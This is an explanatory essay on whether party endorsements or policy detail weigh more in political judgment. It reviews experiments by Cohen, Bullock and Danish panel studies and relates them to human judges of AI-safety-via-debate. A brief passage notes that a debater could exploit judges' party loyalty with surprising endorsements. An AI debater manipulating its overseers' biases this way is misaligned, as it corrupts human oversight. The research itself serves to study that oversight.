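# Whether detailed argument outweighs party endorsement in political judgment, and what this implies for human judges of AI debates

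## What party cues, policy content and arguments are, and how their effects are compared

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge, here a human, reads the exchange and decides between them. AI safety researchers study it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. When the question is political, such as whether a state should expand access to public health insurance, the debaters will give reasons and evidence, and one may also mention which party backs its side. A judge who belongs to a party could weigh the reasons, follow the party without weighing them, or do some of both.

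Political scientists and psychologists have studied for decades whether people rely more on party endorsements or on policy content, mostly using invented newspaper articles rather than AI transcripts, and their findings conflict. Cohen (2003) found that students followed their party's stated position on welfare more than the policy itself, while Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, gave adults a longer article about health care and found that the policy moved them more. Comparing such results requires attention to what each experimenter changed in the text and how each measured the response.

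### The AI debate proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the procedure in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In its simplest version, two agents receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then picks a winner and might be told, for example, to reward whichever agent said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), so each agent has a reason to expose flaws in the other's case. Developers would train the agents by having them play many such games against copies of themselves.

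The debate scheme rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. In their example, two debaters argue about where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full tree of considerations would also include beaches and weather, but the judge sees only one path through it. If strong opponents chose that path, its outcome is evidence about the rest of the tree. Irving and colleagues support this idea with an analogy from complexity theory. If both debaters play optimally, a judge who can check only simple steps could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount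 of memory. A judge who checks single answers without a debate can settle only problems in NP, a class that computer scientists believe is much smaller.

They also ran a small experiment with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier saw six pixels of a handwritten digit and named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest agent and a lying agent each announced a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images.

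Such a dispute ultimately rests on something the judge can check, since neither agent can lie about a pixel. Later experiments with language models also used questions with known answers, so the experimenters could count how often the judge was right. The debates in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for example, concern reading-comprehension questions about a story that the judge cannot see.

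Most political questions have no established correct answer. Whether a state should expand health coverage depends partly on facts, such as the cost, and partly on how much a person values coverage compared with lower taxes. Irving and colleagues conceded that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs in photographs and still doubt it for complex moral questions, and they asked whether argument would move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. They worried especially about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what one already believes. A debate follows a single path, so an honest agent may have to rely on a premise that both agents accept but the judge does not. Many judgments also require combining separate lines of evidence, and they were unsure how well debate would handle these, since it focuses on one line.

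Endorsements are hard to rebut in an AI debate. If a debater truthfully writes that most Democratic legislators voted for a bill, the opponent cannot refute the statement and can only argue that it is irrelevant. But it may be relevant, because a voter who shares the Democrats' aims learns something about a bill from their vote. So even a debate between two perfectly honest agents can contain endorsements, and the outcome will depend on how much weight the judge gives them.

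### What an experimenter can change in a text

A *party cue* is a statement of which parties or party leaders support or oppose a proposal. *Policy content* is the proposal's provisions and their immediate consequences. An *argument* is a reason or piece of evidence for or against the proposal, and changing the argument leaves the proposal itself unchanged.

The article texts in Bullock's *Online Appendix to “Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate”* (2011) illustrate the difference between a party cue and policy content. They describe a fictional governor, David Brady, who wins a House vote on Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In the version without cues, the bill passes by 87 votes to 71, and the reader does not learn how each party voted. A second version identifies Brady as a Democrat and adds that 80 of 89 House Democrats voted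 for the bill and 62 of 69 House Republicans voted against it. In a third version, the parties trade places, but the vote counts and the bill stay the same. If readers of the second and third versions differ in their opinion of the bill, the difference is a *cue effect*.

Bullock measured a *content effect* by changing the bill. In the expansion version, coverage grows for nearly 100,000 recipients, co-payments disappear, and the monthly income limit for a single parent of two rises from $1,334 to $2,184. In the reduction version, coverage shrinks for nearly 100,000 recipients and many of them pay more.

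Measuring an *argument effect* requires another design, in which the proposal stays the same and some readers see an extra reason for or against it. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand used this design in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), with 48 messages on 24 policy issues. They also tested whether the messages still persuaded readers when the leader of their own party, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. Konstantin Vössing (2020) varied both party cues and the justifications that politicians give for a policy of European integration.

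The effect of policy content is different from the effect of arguments, although the two are easily lumped together as "substance". A Democrat who likes the Medicaid expansion and dislikes the cuts will rate two bills differently because she is applying values she already holds. An argument has an effect only if it changes her view of the same bill, so she could show a huge content effect and no argument effect. Because two AI debaters argue about a single proposal, the argument effect is the better guide to how they can influence a judge.

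A debater can still introduce policy content by telling the judge what the bill does, if she doesn't already know. Experimenters can also imitate this by showing the bill's provisions to some readers but not to others. If the party cue has less effect on the readers who see the provisions, the result is called an *attenuation* of the cue effect.

Some experiments don't fully separate policy content from arguments. When Bullock turned the expansion into a cut, he also had to change the arguments, because opponents of the expansion warn of deficits and higher taxes, while opponents of the cuts warn of harm to disabled and elderly people. His content effect therefore includes any effect of those arguments. The appendix also lists an experiment by Berinsky (2009) on military intervention in South Korea, which varied the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties. By the definitions above,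 the reasons are arguments and the casualties are content, but the appendix gives one range of effects for both.

The size of a content effect also depends on how different the experimenter makes the two proposals. For a second experiment, Bullock wrote milder bills, in which the expansion reaches nearly 10,000 recipients instead of 100,000 and the income limit rises only to $1,618. Dollars of eligibility and changes of party label have no common scale, so the claim that content outweighs cues can only mean that one particular change of content had a larger effect than one particular change of cue.

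### Factorial experiments and percent of scale

All of these studies are *factorial* experiments, in which the researcher varies two or more features of a text independently and randomly assigns each reader to one combination. Bullock's first experiment combined each of three cue conditions (no cue, Democrats support, Democrats oppose) with each of two bills, making six articles. Each reader saw only one article, so we can't observe what the same reader would have thought after reading another. But random assignment makes the six groups alike on average, so a difference between group averages estimates the effect of the difference in text.

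Write E[Y | …] for the average opinion in a group. The appendix defines two cue effects against the no-cue condition and subtracts one from the other:

- effect of a "Democrats support" cue = E[Y | support] − E[Y | no cue]
- effect of a "Democrats oppose" cue = E[Y | oppose] − E[Y | no cue]
- effect of reversing the cue = E[Y | support] − E[Y | oppose]

Bullock could estimate only the effect of reversing policy content, because every reader had to read about some bill. He compared this with the effect of reversing party cues, which is a fair comparison. Argument effects, however, are usually measured by comparing a text that includes the argument with one that doesn't, so the effect of reversing a cue is a poor benchmark for them. If a supporting cue raises opinion by 5 points and an opposing cue lowers it by 5, reversing the cue shifts opinion by 10 points, though neither cue alone has a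 larger effect than an argument that shifts opinion by 5.

Researchers also use different answer scales, and *percent of scale* puts their results in a common unit. It is the change in average opinion divided by the distance between the ends of the scale, times 100. On a scale from 1 to 7, that distance is 6, so a change of one point is about 16.7%. On a five-category scale, a change of one step is 25%.

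The appendix uses this measure to compare eleven earlier articles that report factorial experiments with party cues. Only six of them allow an estimate of a content effect alongside the cue effect, and the estimates vary widely. Slothuus and de Vreese (2010) found that party cues moved Danish adults by 13% of the scale on privatising home care for the elderly and by 20% on a trade agreement. Riggle and colleagues (1992) had students rate political candidates. When the students read about one candidate, switching his party moved approval by 3% and changing his voting record moved it by 23%. When they read about two competing candidates, switching party moved approval by 10% and changing the voting records moved it by only 1% to 2%. This reversal is a reason for caution about applying a single ranking of cues and content to AI debate, where the judge always faces two competitors. However, these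 students were rating people and had only a line of text on each of six policies.

Percent of scale also has a weakness, which is that it treats every step as equal. On a seven-point scale, a move from 3 to 5 takes a reader from opposing a bill to supporting it, while a move from 5 to 7 only strengthens existing support. The difference matters for a debate judge, who has to return a verdict, because only the first move would change it.

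### When a cue and an argument meet

The size of each effect on its own leaves open what happens when a reader meets both. A simple model covers the possibilities:

opinion = a + b(cue) + c(argument) + d(cue and argument together)

Here "cue" equals 1 if the text contains the cue and 0 if it does not, and "argument" is coded the same way. The average opinion when the text contains neither is a, the effect of the cue alone is b, and the effect of the argument alone is c. The *interaction*, d, is how much the effect of both together differs from b + c.

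In an invented example, support for a bill runs from 0 to 100 and starts at 50. News that the reader's own party opposes the bill lowers support by 10, and a good argument for the bill raises it by 6. Readers end at 40 if they get only the cue and at 56 if they get only the argument. The result for readers who get both depends on d.

| Pattern | d | Opinion with both | Cue effect among readers of the argument | Argument effect among readers of the cue |
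|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 46 | −10 | +6 |
| Cue cancels the argument | −6 | 40 | −16 | 0 |
| Argument halves the cue effect | +5 | 51 | −5 | +11 |

In the *additive pattern*, an argument has its full effect whether or not the party has taken a position. *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, an article from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy about the 2023 experiment, reports that partisans treated cues and arguments as "two separate pieces of evidence" and combined them. The cue can still outweigh the argument. The reader at 46 was moved by the argument but ends below where she started, because the cue had a larger effect. If she votes for the bill only when her support is above 50, she votes against it, as she would have at 40. Only the reader at 51 votes for it. A study can therefore show clearly that partisans respond to arguments without showing whether arguments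 decide their verdicts.

The interaction is also hard to measure. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and each of the four groups contains 100 readers. The standard error of the argument's effect, averaged over readers with and without the cue, is 2.5 points. The standard error of d is 5 points, because d is a difference between two differences. A true d of −6, enough to cancel the argument's effect completely, would be hard to distinguish from chance. Finding no interaction in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence for the additive pattern.

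Two familiar ideas about partisans predict opposite signs for d in this example. Many people assume that party loyalty distorts how supporters take in information and makes them less receptive to arguments from the other side. In that case, the cue reduces the argument's effect and d is negative. The other idea is that the cue is a shortcut people need less once they know more. If the argument supplies some of that knowledge, d should be positive.

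The shortcut idea comes from dual-process theories in psychology, such as Eagly and Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model. *Heuristic processing* is judging by a simple rule, such as trusting one's party, without weighing the content. *Systematic processing* is making the effort to examine the content. Because this is harder, party cues should most influence people who lack the information to judge the content or the motivation to use it. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and Mckay (2026) point out that this prediction has two parts, one about exposure to policy information and one about effortful thinking, and that earlier tests gave mixed results. In their two experiments, information weakened the effect of the party cue, but effortful thinking as such did not.

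It is less clear how much a judge of AI debates would rely on party labels. Having a lot of information should make the label less useful to her, but having to read a long text may make a shortcut more appealing. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of 100 statements in which a person can follow only three at a time, and a judge in that position might well use a shortcut to avoid working through the other 97. The least engaged readers also don't always rely on cues the most. In Vössing's experiment, in a setting without party competition, the politically invested participants used the cues and the uninvested ones used the justifications.

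## The case that party endorsement outweighs policy content

Geoffrey Cohen made the best-known argument for the power of endorsement in *Party Over Policy* (2003). He argued that partisans trust their party not only to save effort but also to learn what a policy is, such as whether a job programme lifts people out of poverty or pushes them into menial work. They then read the policy's details in that light. If he is right, a more detailed text won't free readers from their party's influence, because that influence shapes what the details mean to them. Someone judging an AI debate could study every line and still adopt her party's position.

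Cohen calls what the party supplies *social meaning*, the fit that people see between a policy and the values they share with others. A reader can infer this fit by comparing a welfare plan's provisions with her beliefs about what welfare is for, but Cohen thinks people more often take it from others whom they trust to share their values. For example, a Republican who learns that her party supports a government job-training programme will tend to see it as teaching useful skills, when she might otherwise have seen it as giving money away.

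The idea goes back to the psychologist Solomon Asch, who asked students in the 1940s for their opinion of "politicians". Students who heard that their peers thought badly of politicians took the word to mean corrupt or low-ranking officials. Those who heard that their peers thought well of politicians pictured statesmen like Franklin Roosevelt.

Cohen expects groups to have this influence only when the policy can be read in more than one way and the group is relevant to the issue. He doesn't expect a party to change many minds about abortion, whose moral meaning is already settled, or about kitchenware, which has nothing to do with parties.

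### Two welfare plans and two endorsements

For Study 1, Cohen recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students. He chose people who identified strongly with a party and felt strongly about welfare, though he loosened the criteria for conservatives because there were few of them. He told the students he was studying memory for current events and would test their recall, which gave them a reason to read carefully. Each student then read what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare proposal.

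Half of the students read about a generous plan that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus $200 for each additional child. It also provided full medical insurance, food stamps, housing and day-care subsidies, job training and two years of college tuition. Benefits lasted eight years, after which the state guaranteed a job. The other half read about a stringent plan that paid $250 a month, plus $50 for each additional child, covered only part of medical costs and ended permanently after a year and a half. According to Cohen, no real American programme was as generous as the first or as stringent as the second.

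The report also said either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse. It quoted a politician from each party. Students rated their support from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Cohen excluded seven students, mostly because they had badly misremembered the report, which left 72.

| Students | Plan | Average support if Democrats back it | Average support if Republicans back it | Difference made by the cue |
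|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Generous | 5.22 | 3.75 | 1.47 |
| Liberal | Stringent | 5.70 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Conservative | Generous | 2.38 | 6.13 | 3.75 |
| Conservative | Stringent | 3.00 | 4.86 | 1.86 |

In every row, students rated the plan higher when their own party backed it. The four differences average 2.56 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 43% of its range. Reversing the party endorsement also moved the average rating across the midpoint of 4 in all four rows. Democratic support led liberals to favour a plan that would cut a family off after 18 months, and Republican support led conservatives to favour the most lavish welfare plan in the country.

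The effect of content comes from comparing the two plans while the endorsement stays the same.

| Students | Party backing the plan | Plan they rated higher | Difference made by the plan | Does the preference fit their ideology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Democrats | Stringent | 0.48 | No |
| Liberal | Republicans | Generous | 1.20 | Yes |
| Conservative | Democrats | Stringent | 0.62 | Yes |
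| Conservative | Republicans | Generous | 1.27 | No |

These differences average 0.89 points, or about 15% of the scale. By this measure the cue mattered nearly three times as much as the content. Bullock's online appendix gives ranges of 25% to 43% for the cue and 15% to 21% for content in Cohen's article. The averages here are therefore at the top of the cue range and the bottom of the content range, which is the combination most favorable to Cohen's thesis.

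Yet Cohen reported that content had no direct effect on either group of partisans, which seems to contradict the 15% figure. The results differ because Cohen tested whether liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the stringent one, which is an interaction between ideology and content. The last column of the table shows that the students' preference fits their ideology in two rows and goes against it in the other two. If we count the first kind as positive and the second as negative, the four differences almost cancel, leaving 0.02 points, or 0.3% of the scale. The 15% figure is an average of absolute differences, which ignores direction, so nothing cancels. Content did change the ratings, but it didn't pull students toward the plan that suited their stated beliefs.

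Part of the 15% is also noise, because each cell had only about nine students and individual ratings had a standard deviation of nearly one point. Even if the plans made no difference, chance would produce an average absolute difference of around 6% of the scale. The cue effect is much too large for noise of this size to matter.

The rest of the content effect arose because students rated a plan higher when it came from an unexpected party. With Republican backing, the generous plan averaged 4.94 and the stringent one 3.70. With Democratic backing, the stringent plan did slightly better, though the difference was only marginally significant. Cohen hadn't predicted this. He suggested that people may prefer moderates to extremists, think harder about a surprising message, or trust a source who goes against its own bias. Each explanation implies that the students noticed what was in the plan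 and used it to judge the endorsement. The highest rating in the study, 6.13, came from conservatives who read that Republicans supported generous welfare. A debater who wanted to exploit party loyalty would do well to look for endorsements of this kind.

### What the students preferred without a cue

Study 1 doesn't show whether these students cared about the plans, so Cohen ran Study 2, in which some students saw no endorsement. All 54 participants were liberals because he had run short of conservatives. Those who saw no endorsement rated the generous plan at 4.75 and the stringent plan at 3.31, a difference of 24% of the scale. Thirteen conservatives, recruited separately, preferred the stringent plan by 4.57 to 3.17. So both liberals and conservatives noticed the differences between the plans and cared about them.

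The remaining liberals read either that Democrats backed the stringent plan or that Republicans backed the generous one. Their preferences flipped, to 5.00 for the stringent plan and 3.20 for the generous one. Cohen concluded that students with a party cue "gave no weight to objective policy content". But this study can't show that, because he left out the two natural pairings, a generous plan from Democrats and a stringent one from Republicans, so the cue always favored the opposite plan from the content. The liberals' 1.80-point preference for the stringent plan would be the same whether content had no effect and reversing the cue had a 1.80-point effect, or content kept its full 1.44-point effect and reversing the cue had a 3.24-point effect in the other direction.

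Study 1 includes all the pairings, so it can separate these possibilities. If content had kept the influence it had on readers without a cue, the students would have preferred the plan that suited their ideology by roughly 1.4 points. They preferred it by 0.02, with a margin of error a little under half a point. The evidence that endorsement removed the influence of content, rather than merely outweighing it, therefore comes from comparing 72 students in one experiment with a different group in another. That comparison supports Cohen, but it is narrow evidence for such a general claim.

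Cohen also tested whether knowledgeable students resisted the cue. He asked the students to rate how much they knew about welfare, and those above the median followed their party about as much as the rest. But with 54 people, he could have detected only a large difference.

In a further experiment, Cohen gave 29 liberals the generous plan, either alone or with percentages showing that Democratic legislators opposed it, this time without the politicians' quotes. Support averaged 5.20 without the percentages and 4.07 with them, a fall of 19% of the scale. This is smaller than the 26% by which Republican backing lowered support for the same plan in Study 2, but it shows that reporting legislators' positions is enough to move opinion.

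### Whether the students read less carefully

One possible explanation is that a party cue makes people stop reading. A student who sees that Democrats support a bill might skim the rest, and then we could learn little from Cohen's results about a judge who has to read a whole debate. The cue might also change the range of policies that readers imagine. A liberal who learns that Democrats want to pay $250 a month might assume that Republicans want to pay even less, which would make $250 look generous.

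In Study 3, Cohen showed 31 conservative students the two plans side by side. He moderated the plans somewhat to keep the report believable, so the generous one now paid $1,000 a month for seven years and the stringent one $400 a month for three. Without party cues, students favoured the stringent plan by 4.71 to 3.00. When they read that Republicans backed the generous plan and Democrats the stringent one, they favoured the generous plan by 5.00 to 3.57. Preferences still reversed when students could see both plans, so the effect doesn't depend on what readers imagine the other party would offer.

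To check for skimming, Cohen asked students how carefully they had read, gave them three minutes to list their thoughts and asked them to write down everything they remembered. On average, students who saw the cue rated their effort at 6.29 out of 7, listed 6.46 thoughts and recalled 9.82 details. Those who didn't see it rated their effort at 5.85, listed 7.50 thoughts and recalled 10.14 details. None of these differences was significant, but after exclusions each group had only about 14 people, so the study could have missed a moderate drop in effort. In Study 4, which had more participants, students who saw a cue listed slightly more thoughts and recalled slightly more details than the others. Together, these results make skimming an unlikely explanation.

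Cohen had also predicted that the cue would make students think more favourably about the plan their party supported. In Study 3, however, the balance of positive and negative thoughts about each plan was the same in both groups, even though the groups rated the plans very differently. Cohen blamed the three-minute limit, which left little time to comment on two plans. He may be right, but his evidence for a change of meaning still rests on Study 4.

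### How the same programme came to look different

In Study 4, 49 liberal students read an article, made to look as if it came from *The Economist*, about a government programme that guaranteed training and a job to people on welfare. Participation was mandatory, and businesses received a tax incentive for hiring welfare recipients. The article projected higher employment and described the existing alternative, $750 a month with food stamps and medical insurance. Some of the students also read that Democrats opposed the programme and Republicans supported it.

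Support fell from 4.97 without the cue to 3.67 with it, or by 22% of the scale. Cohen also asked the students to write a signed editorial, which he said would go to a campus institute and inform policymakers, and they had to choose a form for either supporters or opponents. Of the students who saw no cue, 76% wrote in favour, while 71% of those who knew that Democrats opposed the programme wrote against it. This choice is the closest thing in Cohen's article to a debate judge's verdict, and the cue changed it for nearly half of the group.

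The students' editorials suggest that they reached their judgments by filling gaps in the programme's description to match their party's verdict. Two coders, who didn't know which article each student had read, counted references to generous features, such as good wages, and to harsh ones, such as menial labour. The article had left such features open. Of the students with the cue, 54% depicted a mostly harsh programme, compared with 16% of those without it. Students with the cue also rated the programme itself as more conservative, at 5.00 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), compared with 3.80 among those without it.

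The party cue also changed liberals' moral arguments. Liberals who saw no cue appealed about equally to personal responsibility and humanitarian relief. They could see the programme as serving both because it helped poor people support themselves. Those who knew Democrats opposed it wrote more about the urgency of direct relief and less about responsibility. The average score was 2.68 without the cue and 2.09 with it, on a coders' scale from 1 (purely humanitarian) to 5 (purely individualistic).

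Cohen then tested whether these changes could account for the fall in support. Adjusting for how favourable each student's thoughts were cut the effect of the cue by almost half. Also adjusting for how conservative the student thought the programme was and how much the editorial stressed individual responsibility eliminated it. This fits his theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, in which students adopt their party's position and then find reasons for it. They wrote the editorials at the end, when many had presumably made up their minds. Cohen assigned the cue at random but only observed the thoughts, so he can't establish whether they came before or after the change in attitude. He himself raised the possibility that students change their attitude to avoid the discomfort of disagreeing with their party.

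If the cue works by filling gaps in a description, a debater can reduce its effect by stating what wages the jobs pay. But if readers settle on the party's position first, they will respond to that fact by looking for a different objection. Study 4 gives some support to the first explanation, because the cue mostly did not change how students evaluated clearly described features. For example, students in both groups disliked mandatory participation about equally, although those with the cue mentioned it more often. The exception was the tax incentive, which students judged less favourably when they knew that Democrats opposed the programme.

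Cohen reports in a footnote that he also varied the arguments in the article. One version appealed to attractive economic and ethical principles, and the other cited scientific evidence that the programme worked. Students rated the appeals to principle as weak if they knew that Democrats opposed the programme, and as strong if they didn't. Both groups rated the scientific evidence as strong, yet the evidence made no difference to their support for the programme. Cohen took this to mean that participants "ignored or discounted recognizably strong arguments" that contradicted their group.

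That would be bad news for AI debate, where the hope is that a judge who recognises the better argument will act on it. But Cohen found that, overall, the scientific evidence raised support no more than the appeals to principle did, and he found no sign that this depended on the party cue. So the cue can't have deprived the evidence of its influence. The two kinds of argument may have been about equally persuasive, and with a dozen students in each combination, a modest difference would have been hard to detect.

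Other researchers have tested whether ambiguity matters as Cohen supposed. In a survey experiment summarised for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2019), they asked people about taxes, preschool funding and unemployment benefits, which differ in how easily people can place them as liberal or conservative. On the more ambiguous issues, respondents tended to follow their party whichever side it took. They needed less guidance on issues they could place easily.

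### What the students thought had influenced them

Few of Cohen's participants believed that their party had swayed them. In Study 1, they rated how much different factors had contributed to their attitude, from 1 to 7. They gave 5.71 to the details of the proposal and 5.88 to their own philosophy of government, but only 3.25 to what the typical Democrat or Republican believes. Participants in the later studies answered similarly. In Study 4, students who had read that Democrats opposed the programme rated its details as more influential (6.00) than students who hadn't (5.19).

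Participants in Study 4 understood that parties influence opinion but thought of themselves as exceptions. They rated the influence of party lawmakers at 3.43 for themselves, 5.24 for the average Democrat at their school and 5.61 for the average Republican.

Cohen described students as blind to their party's influence because those with a cue didn't rate it significantly higher than those without one. But in all four experiments where he made that comparison, the students with a cue gave the higher rating, by between 0.51 and 0.56 points. Each difference alone could be chance, but four such similar ones hint at slight awareness, though it falls well short of the actual effect. People running debates with human judges should therefore be wary of asking them whether party loyalty affected the verdict, since a sincere "no" is weak evidence that it didn't.

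### Followers of real leaders

Cohen's participants were students reading about invented proposals, and he acknowledged that young people's political beliefs may be easier to change than older adults'. He also noted that party loyalty might be weaker among the young, which would make his estimates too low.

Later researchers studied adults and real politicians. In the United States it is hard to tell loyalty to a party from agreement with its ideology, because Republicans are mostly conservative and Democrats mostly liberal. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, separated the two by showing people genuine statements by Donald Trump, who had taken both conservative and liberal positions. A principled conservative should accept only his conservative positions, while a loyalist should accept both.

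Barber and Pope found many loyalists, people who accepted Trump's position whether it was liberal or conservative. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people with little political knowledge were among the most likely to do so. So were self-described conservatives, which led Barber and Pope to doubt what that label means to those who use it. According to a later article, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope also found that Barack Obama influenced Democrats, though they demonstrated the effect more strongly for Trump.

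This supports Cohen's finding that partisans will follow their side against their professed ideology. It doesn't show that endorsement outweighs policy content, because Barber and Pope compared a leader's influence with that of general ideology and did not vary a bill's provisions as Cohen did. Cohen's better-informed students followed their party as much as the others did, but in Barber and Pope's larger study, people who knew less about politics followed the leader more. This doesn't show that informing someone about one bill, as a debate would, makes her behave like a person who has followed politics for years.

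### When Danish parties changed their minds

The most realistic evidence comes from Denmark. After the financial crisis of 2008, Rune Slothuus, a political scientist at Aarhus University, guessed that the parties would soon have to propose welfare cuts, so he began asking a panel of citizens about possible reforms before any party had suggested them. As he expected, the centre-right government cut how long people could draw unemployment benefits from four years to two in 2010. In his New Year's speech of 2011, the Liberal prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, proposed abolishing a popular early-retirement scheme.

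Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, interviewed the same people in five waves around these events. They compared voters whose party had changed its position with similar voters whose party had not. On both issues, voters whose party had changed moved about 15 percentage points toward the new position. Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow* gives the averages on a scale from 0 to 1. Among supporters of the Liberals and the Danish People's Party, which both changed course on unemployment benefits, support for the cut rose from 0.57 to 0.71. Support for abolishing early retirement rose from 0.69 to 0.87 after the prime minister's speech. Because the panel followed the same people, the rise can't come from opponents of the cuts leaving the party.

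Slothuus and Bisgaard report that the parties reversed opinions, leading supporters who had opposed cuts to favour them. However, average opinion was above the middle of the scale even before the announcements, so the typical supporter was already mildly in favour and became more so.

The shift is also much smaller than in Cohen's Study 1, where reversing the cue moved students by 43% of the scale. Danish voters had lived with these schemes for years and heard several parties argue about them, while Cohen's students were seeing an invented plan for the first time. But the Danish parties still moved opinion on unemployment benefits, even though real money was at stake and the researchers writing for LSE thought people could judge this issue without much help from a party.

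The Danish study can't isolate the effect of the endorsement. A government that announces a cut also explains it, and its supporters had weeks to hear about deficits and public debt. Voters of other parties could hear the same explanations, and their opinions hardly moved, which suggests that the source mattered. But those voters also heard objections from their own parties. Slothuus believes that parties mostly inform their voters and that the voters aren't following blindly. If so, some of the 15 points came from argument, though people accepted that argument because of who was making it.

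Nemčok and colleagues built on the Danish study with another natural experiment on welfare cuts. They describe voters' preferences as elastic enough to include positions that contradict their ideology. Voters seem less willing to give up their self-interest. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *Party over Pocketbook?*, studied a dispute over the pay and working rights of Danish public employees, some of whom supported a party that took the other side. The party's stance moved its supporters at least as much as in earlier research. It made the public employees among them less insistent on their own interests but did not get them to oppose those interests.

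## The case that detailed policy information weighs more than endorsement

Bullock argued in 2011 that party cues may look powerful because people usually know almost nothing else about a policy. He concluded that when voters do have information about a policy, it affects their opinions at least as much as cues from party leaders. A person who has just read a long AI debate about a bill knows far more about it than most voters ever will. If Bullock is right, studies of people who know little about a policy will overestimate how much that person relies on their party.

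Suppose a survey asks a Democrat about "House Bill 593" and mentions only that her party supports it. She will probably rely on that clue because it is the only one she has. If the survey also explains that the bill extends health coverage to 100,000 people, she can decide whether she wants that. Her party's support was useful mainly as a sign of what the bill might do, and now she knows what it does. Cohen would reply that she still relies on her party to interpret what the bill does. Both accounts predict that people who know little about a bill will follow their party, but they disagree about people who know a lot.

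Bullock could test whether a policy's content outweighs party cues, but not whether detailed information weakens the influence of those cues, because all his readers received a detailed account of a bill. Tappin and McKay later took up the second question.

### A longer article about Medicaid

For his first experiment, Bullock recruited 2,473 American adults who identified with a party. Each read one of the six versions of his article about Governor Brady's Medicaid bill. The versions were 627 to 647 words long, and according to the online appendix, ten of the article's sixteen paragraphs dealt with policy. Most earlier experimenters had given their readers a few sentences at most.

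The expansion article gave details that few voters would ever look up. Medicaid would pay for an eye examination every year instead of every two years. Disabled people with jobs could earn up to $2,600 a month and still qualify, up from $1,940. About 23,700 children would gain coverage because their families would no longer have to pay monthly premiums. The article also gave reasons to object. Medicaid enrollment had doubled in a dozen years, the program's cost had nearly tripled, and it took up almost 29% of the state's budget.

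Bullock's party cue was hard to miss. Each party's legislators split about 90 to 10, in opposite directions, and the article also gave the party of the governor, his allies, his opponents and two legislators it quoted. Cohen's cue was about as lopsided, so if Bullock's had a smaller effect, the reason is probably not that it was weaker.

The version without cues also changed the job of David Toolan, the critic of the expansion. He was the head of a nonprofit group in that version, but a member of the House budget committee in the versions with cues. This doesn't affect Bullock's main estimate of the cue effect, which compares the two versions in which the parties swap positions.

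Participants rated the bill on a seven-point scale. Changing the bill from a reduction to an expansion moved the average rating by 1.68 points, or 28% of the scale. Reversing the party cue moved it by 0.65 points, or 11%. The effect of content was about two and a half times that of the cue, nearly the reverse of Cohen's result.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of changing the policy | Effect of reversing the cue |
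|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, Study 1 | 72 students | 15% | 43% |
| Bullock, Experiment 1 | 2,473 adults | 28% | 11% |
| Bullock, Experiment 2 | 3,713 adults | 21% | 9% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for Bullock's figures. He had roughly 410 readers for each version of the article.

The content effect is 13 points of the scale larger in Bullock's study than in Cohen's first study, and the cue effect is 32 points smaller. Bullock's longer text may have made the cue less useful, but his participants were also less attached to their party than the strong partisans Cohen hand-picked. Such people would probably follow their party less whatever they read, so we can't tell from these two studies how much of the difference comes from the participants and how much from the text.

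A cue effect of 11% can still decide a verdict. A reader might rate the bill at 4.3, slightly above the midpoint, if her party backed it. With the endorsements reversed, an average cue effect would lower her rating to 3.65, slightly below the midpoint. Her party would then determine whether she supports or opposes the bill, even though she has read more than 600 words about it. Readers with a clear preference for one bill would stay on the same side.

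### Smaller changes to the bill

In Bullock's second experiment, with 3,713 partisans, policy content still had more than twice the effect of the party cue, at 21% of the scale against an estimated 9%. The experiment addressed a reasonable suspicion that he had got his earlier result by making the two bills so different. One gave coverage to nearly 100,000 people and the other took it away from nearly 100,000, which is about as far apart as two realistic Medicaid bills can be. In the second experiment, he added milder bills that affected nearly 10,000 people.

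This makes the finding more robust, though it applies only to bills that differ as much as Bullock's did. Legislators sometimes fight over changes of that size, so the comparison is reasonable, but they also fight over technical amendments that few readers could tell apart.

A bigger limitation for AI debate is that Bullock varied the bill's content, which debaters can't change. He gave every reader arguments from both sides, so his experiments don't show how much an additional argument would have changed readers' views.

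### Democrats and Republicans

The averages in the table hide a large difference between the parties. Democrats responded far more to the bill than to the cue. Republicans responded about equally to both in the first experiment but more to the cue in the second, where reversing the cue moved them by 0.73 points (12% of the scale) and changing the bill moved them by 0.30 points (5%).

So in Bullock's second experiment, Republicans fit Cohen's thesis better than Bullock's. If the two effects add, the average Republican would prefer the bill her party backed, by about 0.4 points, even when she would have liked the other bill slightly better without endorsements. The average Democrat would choose the bill she liked better without endorsements, whichever party backed it.

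Republicans stand out mainly for reacting so little, on average, to a change in the bill, and less for following their leaders. For both parties together, the second experiment's estimates work out at about 0.54 points for the cue and 1.26 for content. The Republicans' cue effect was only 0.19 points above the joint figure, while their content effect was 0.96 points below it.

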